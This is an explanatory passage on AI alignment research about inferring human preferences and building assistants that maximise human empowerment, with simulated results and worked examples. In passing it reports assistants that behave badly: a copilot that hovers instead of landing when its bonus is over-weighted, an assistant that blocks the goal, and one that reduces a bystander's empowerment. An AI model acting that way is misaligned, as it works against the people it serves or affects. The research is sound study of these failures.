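Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) studied this kind of error systematically in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. Their opening example is a shopper who buys an expensive, brightly packaged bag of peanuts because it is the only one she notices. If a robot's model assumes she compared it with a cheaper, fuller bag on the same shelf, the robot will infer that she likes bright packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

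They sort such errors into five classes by how the observer's list of alternatives differs from the person's real one and whether the person had access to the best alternative on either list. They leave out cases where the person does something not on the observer's list, because the observer would then know the list was wrong.

| Class | The observer's list, compared with the person's | Did the person have the best alternative? | Mean regret |
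|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | shorter | yes | 0.04 |
| A2 | longer | yes | −0.04 |
| A3 | partly different | yes | −0.001 |
| B2 | longer | no | 0.228 |
| B3 | partly different | no | 2.059 |

The figures come from simulations on four grids of 20 by 20 squares. Each square had an amount of lava between 0 and 1, and the goal was in the lower right corner. The reward for a path was a weighted sum of the lava it crossed, the steps it took and whether it reached the goal. Freedman and colleagues first collected every path that would be best under at least one possible set of weights, then drew the two lists from this collection at random, six pairs per grid for each class. A simulated person showed the robot the best path on her list. The robot inferred the weights by assuming that she had chosen from its own list by softmax, then acted on them. Regret is how much less reward it earned than a robot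 that knew the person's real list. A negative figure means that the robot happened to do better with the wrong list.

Median regret was 0 in every class, so most mistakes did no harm. The high mean for B3 comes from a few very bad runs, the worst with a regret of 24.7. With only 24 runs per class, the means are uncertain, and the small benefit in A2 could easily be due to chance. The errors also tended to make the robot overconfident in A1 and A3 and underconfident in A2 and B2.

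Freedman and colleagues also prove that expected regret is zero under two conditions. The two lists must come from a symmetric distribution, so that any pair is as likely as the same pair swapped, and the person must pick the same path from either list. Swapping the lists then turns a loss into an equal gain, so losses and gains cancel on average. Classes A1 and A2 together meet these conditions.

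An observer of real people cannot rely much on this result. An observer who always counts every physically possible route makes errors in only one direction, so the errors do not cancel out. People who lack a skill also often act differently than they would if they had it, which violates the second condition.

A fifth grid shows the effect a systematic error can have. The person considered only paths that ended at the goal, as many people might on hearing the word "goal", while the robot also considered paths that ended elsewhere, including one that avoided the lava. She showed the robot a long path through lava because it was the best one she had thought of. The robot became less certain than it should have been, and its regret was 0.666, about three times the average for B2.

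In B3, the robot can conclude the opposite of the truth, because what the person did may be the worst item on the robot's list. The same can happen on a walk. Suppose the woman dislikes walking and knows two routes, of 14 and 16 blocks. She takes the shorter one. The observer compares two hypotheses with β = 1, that each block costs her 1 unit and that each block pleases her by 1 unit:

| Routes the observer thinks she chose from | Conclusion from one walk |
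|---|---|
| 14 and 16 blocks (correct) | she dislikes walking, 7 to 1 |
| 10, 12, 14 and 16 blocks (class B2) | she likes walking, 7 to 1 |
| 10, 12 and 14 blocks (class B3) | she likes walking, 55 to 1 |

The observer in the last row includes routes she does not know and leaves out one that she does. The longer route in the B2 row at least shows that she could have walked farther and did not. Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large set of alternatives when in doubt, since this makes B3 less likely. That seems sensible if the choice is between B2 and B3, but the estimate in the B2 row is still wrong.

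### Separating preferences from planning

These corrections all assume something about how a person gets from what she wants to what she does. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that an observer cannot learn this from behavior alone. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. In their argument, the observer already knows the person's policy π in every state and looks for pairs (p, R) that satisfy p(R) = π.

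Every reward function belongs to some such pair, because one possible planner produces π whatever the reward is. Observing more behavior cannot help, because the observer already knows all of it.

One might hope to exclude such contrived planners by favoring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Three contrived pairs turn out to be about as short as any explanation of the policy could be, since each needs little more than π itself:

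| Planner | Reward | What it would mean for the woman |
|---|---|---|
| does π whatever the reward | 0 for everything | She wants nothing and would walk past her office regardless |
| takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action she takes, 0 for the rest | Every turn she makes is exactly what she wants |
| takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each action she takes, 0 for the rest | She hates every turn she makes and always picks the worst |

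If a sensible pair of planner and reward fits her behavior, the pair with both reversed fits it too. The program that describes the reversed pair is hardly longer, so we cannot use simplicity to distinguish what she wants from its opposite.

The argument also requires a sensible explanation to be longer than the contrived ones. This is its least secure step, and Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture. They reason that a sensible explanation would have to specify in detail how strong each human bias is, and that people disagree about what counts as rational, so the explanation would contain information that is not in the behavior. Which explanation is shorter also depends on the programming language. A language could be designed so that a single symbol stands for the sensible explanation, and nobody has settled which languages are reasonable.

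People judge each other's wishes every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann answer this objection by saying that people must share assumptions they did not get from observation, and they hope that a small number of these will be enough. They point to a method that starts from a nearly rational planner and adjusts it to fit a person's systematic errors.

A real observer has seen only part of the person's behavior. A reward function that just lists the turns the woman has made predicts nothing about a street she has yet to walk down, so what she does there can count against it. New behavior can't exclude a mirror image, though, because it makes the same predictions as the original everywhere. To exclude it, the observer has to assume that people mostly steer toward what they want.

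The methods for inferring hierarchies all make this mild assumption. They also assume a good deal more, such as softmax choice among options that lead to plausible places. When one of them separates a skill from a preference, its answer depends partly on those assumptions. Counting what a person can do has the same problem, because the count depends on what she would do if she wanted something else. Under the planner in the table's first row, the woman would end up at the station whatever she wanted, so she would have 0 bits.

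### Assistants that maximize empowerment

Several research groups have built or designed assistants that try to increase a person's empowerment instead of guessing her goal. Such an assistant still needs some account of what she can do.

Du and colleagues use a flat count in their first experiment. A simulated person stands on a grid, trapped by blocks too heavy for her to move, and the assistant moves them. It assumes that she can step into any free neighboring square, samples 1,000 sequences of moves and counts the distinct results. When she was trapped in the center, this assistant freed her to reach her goal in every trial. A second assistant, which inferred her goal from two candidates, also succeeded every time when the true goal was one of the two, and took 2.6 steps on average instead of 4.8. When the true goal was not a candidate, the second assistant succeeded only 55 percent of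 the time, because it sometimes put a block on top of the goal. The flat count fairly described this simulated person's options, since she could walk into any free square.

In an experiment with twenty people, Du and colleagues used a cruder measure. The participants tried to land a simulated spacecraft with the help of a computer copilot. The copilot earned a bonus for states from which ten random sequences of actions would lead to widely scattered positions, so the bonus assumed no piloting skill. The bonus still raised the rate of successful landings from 17 to 33 percent, mainly because the copilot kept the craft steady. When the researchers gave the bonus too much weight, the copilot hovered, which kept many future positions within reach but prevented the landing that the players wanted.

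*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers et al., 2024) measures a person's effective empowerment, which is how much her actions affect the future given her current behavior. This requires no list of her skills. The paper proves that, over a long enough horizon, raising effective empowerment also raises a lower limit on the reward she can expect on average. The proof assumes that she makes softmax choices, that her possible goals are spread evenly over all states, and that every state is reachable. The second assumption does not hold for the woman with three destinations.

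The measure also underestimates the power of a person who has many options but acts predictably. If she always walks to the station by the same route, her action at every corner is predictable and carries no information, so her effective empowerment is 0 even if she could go to ten other places. In one kitchen of a cooking game, a simulated cook scored 91 points with this assistant and 69 with a helper that acted randomly. Myers and colleagues did not test the method with real people.

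Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, apply a related idea to programming. Their assistant learns to write predictable code and to stop where the programmer has a real decision to make. To find that point, a language model estimates how likely each stretch of human-written code is, and the assistant trains on the longest stretch whose probability stays above a threshold. For example, if the threshold is 25 percent, a stretch of four words with a probability of 90 percent each stays above it, with a combined probability of 66 percent. If the next word has a probability of only 30 percent, the combined probability falls to 20 percent, and the assistant learns to stop before that word.

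This resembles a search for the boundaries between options, but the boundaries are those of code in general. A step that is routine for most programmers may be a decision for the one using the assistant, and a beginner may not understand what the assistant has filled in. In a study with 18 people, 78 percent preferred the assistant to a strong alternative, and participants deleted 26 percent fewer of the characters they had accepted. So predictability seems to be a useful guide, at least in code.

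Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, come closest to counting what a particular person can use. For each goal g that someone might have, they take C(g), the probability that she would reach it if she tried, with a discount for delay. Her power is then

log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ, summed over all possible goals

where ζ is greater than 1 and gives extra weight to goals she can reach reliably. They suggest ζ = 2. If she can reach k goals at once and without fail, her power is log₂ k, as before.

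Because C(g) depends on how she would act, adding alternatives can make her less powerful. Heitzig and Potham consider someone who makes softmax choices from a menu and may pick the wrong item. If getting the item she wants is worth 1 and β is 2, her power peaks at 1.09 bits with about six items and falls to 0.69 bits with 19. An assistant that overestimated her β as 3 would offer her 19. A flat count would give 4.2 bits for 19 items and would keep rising as more were added.

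The method takes its model of the person as given. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), that model is a mixture of habit and softmax choice. The model could in principle include options, but neither paper infers them from behavior. Heitzig and Potham warn that a convenient but inaccurate model of the person could lead the assistant into wishful thinking, and call for independent attempts to find such failures.

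Even an accurate model of one person leaves out other people the assistant may affect. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows that an assistant can reduce a bystander's empowerment while helping its user.

### Skills already seen and skills still possible

An observer could count only the skills a person has shown, or everything she could physically do. The argument for the narrower count is that it rests on evidence. An observer using it would have favored the ramp over the footpath, and would not credit anyone with shortcuts they have never heard of.

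The narrow count leaves out paths that a person could still learn. A newcomer who has made one trip would have 0 bits, although she may know the whole town in a month. The count can also be self-confirming, because if the town closes every path she has not used, she can never learn them. Ji and colleagues make the related point that the skills an artificial agent has found so far give only a lower bound on its empowerment.

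The wide count avoids this problem and assumes nothing about anyone's limits. But it overstates what she can do today, by a factor of more than eight for the 25 cells, and it rewards help she may never use. Freedman and colleagues recommend a large set for a different purpose, inferring what someone wants. Such a set may reduce the worst errors about her wishes but still be a poor guide to what she can do on her own.

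Heitzig and Potham's formula can give partial weight to places she doesn't know yet, if the state of the world includes what she knows. The longer she would need to learn about a place, the less it counts. Suppose she knows three destinations and could learn five more, and each day of delay multiplies the value of those five by 0.99. With ζ = 2, she has 2.83 bits if learning takes ten days and 1.88 bits if it takes a hundred, compared with 1.58 if she can never learn them and 3 if she already knows all eight. The observer would need to estimate how fast she learns, which none of these assistance methods does.

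People may themselves care about what they could learn to do. Dai and colleagues define a version of empowerment that counts the mental models a person could build, rather than the outcomes she can bring about now. In their flask experiment, this version best predicted how much detail people chose to see, while ordinary empowerment best predicted which flask they acted on.

The right count also depends on how long the decision will last. For an assistant deciding which directions to offer this morning, the woman's three destinations are a better guide than 25 cells. A count of three is far too low for a town deciding whether to build over the footpath permanently, because she could learn to go to many more places over the years.
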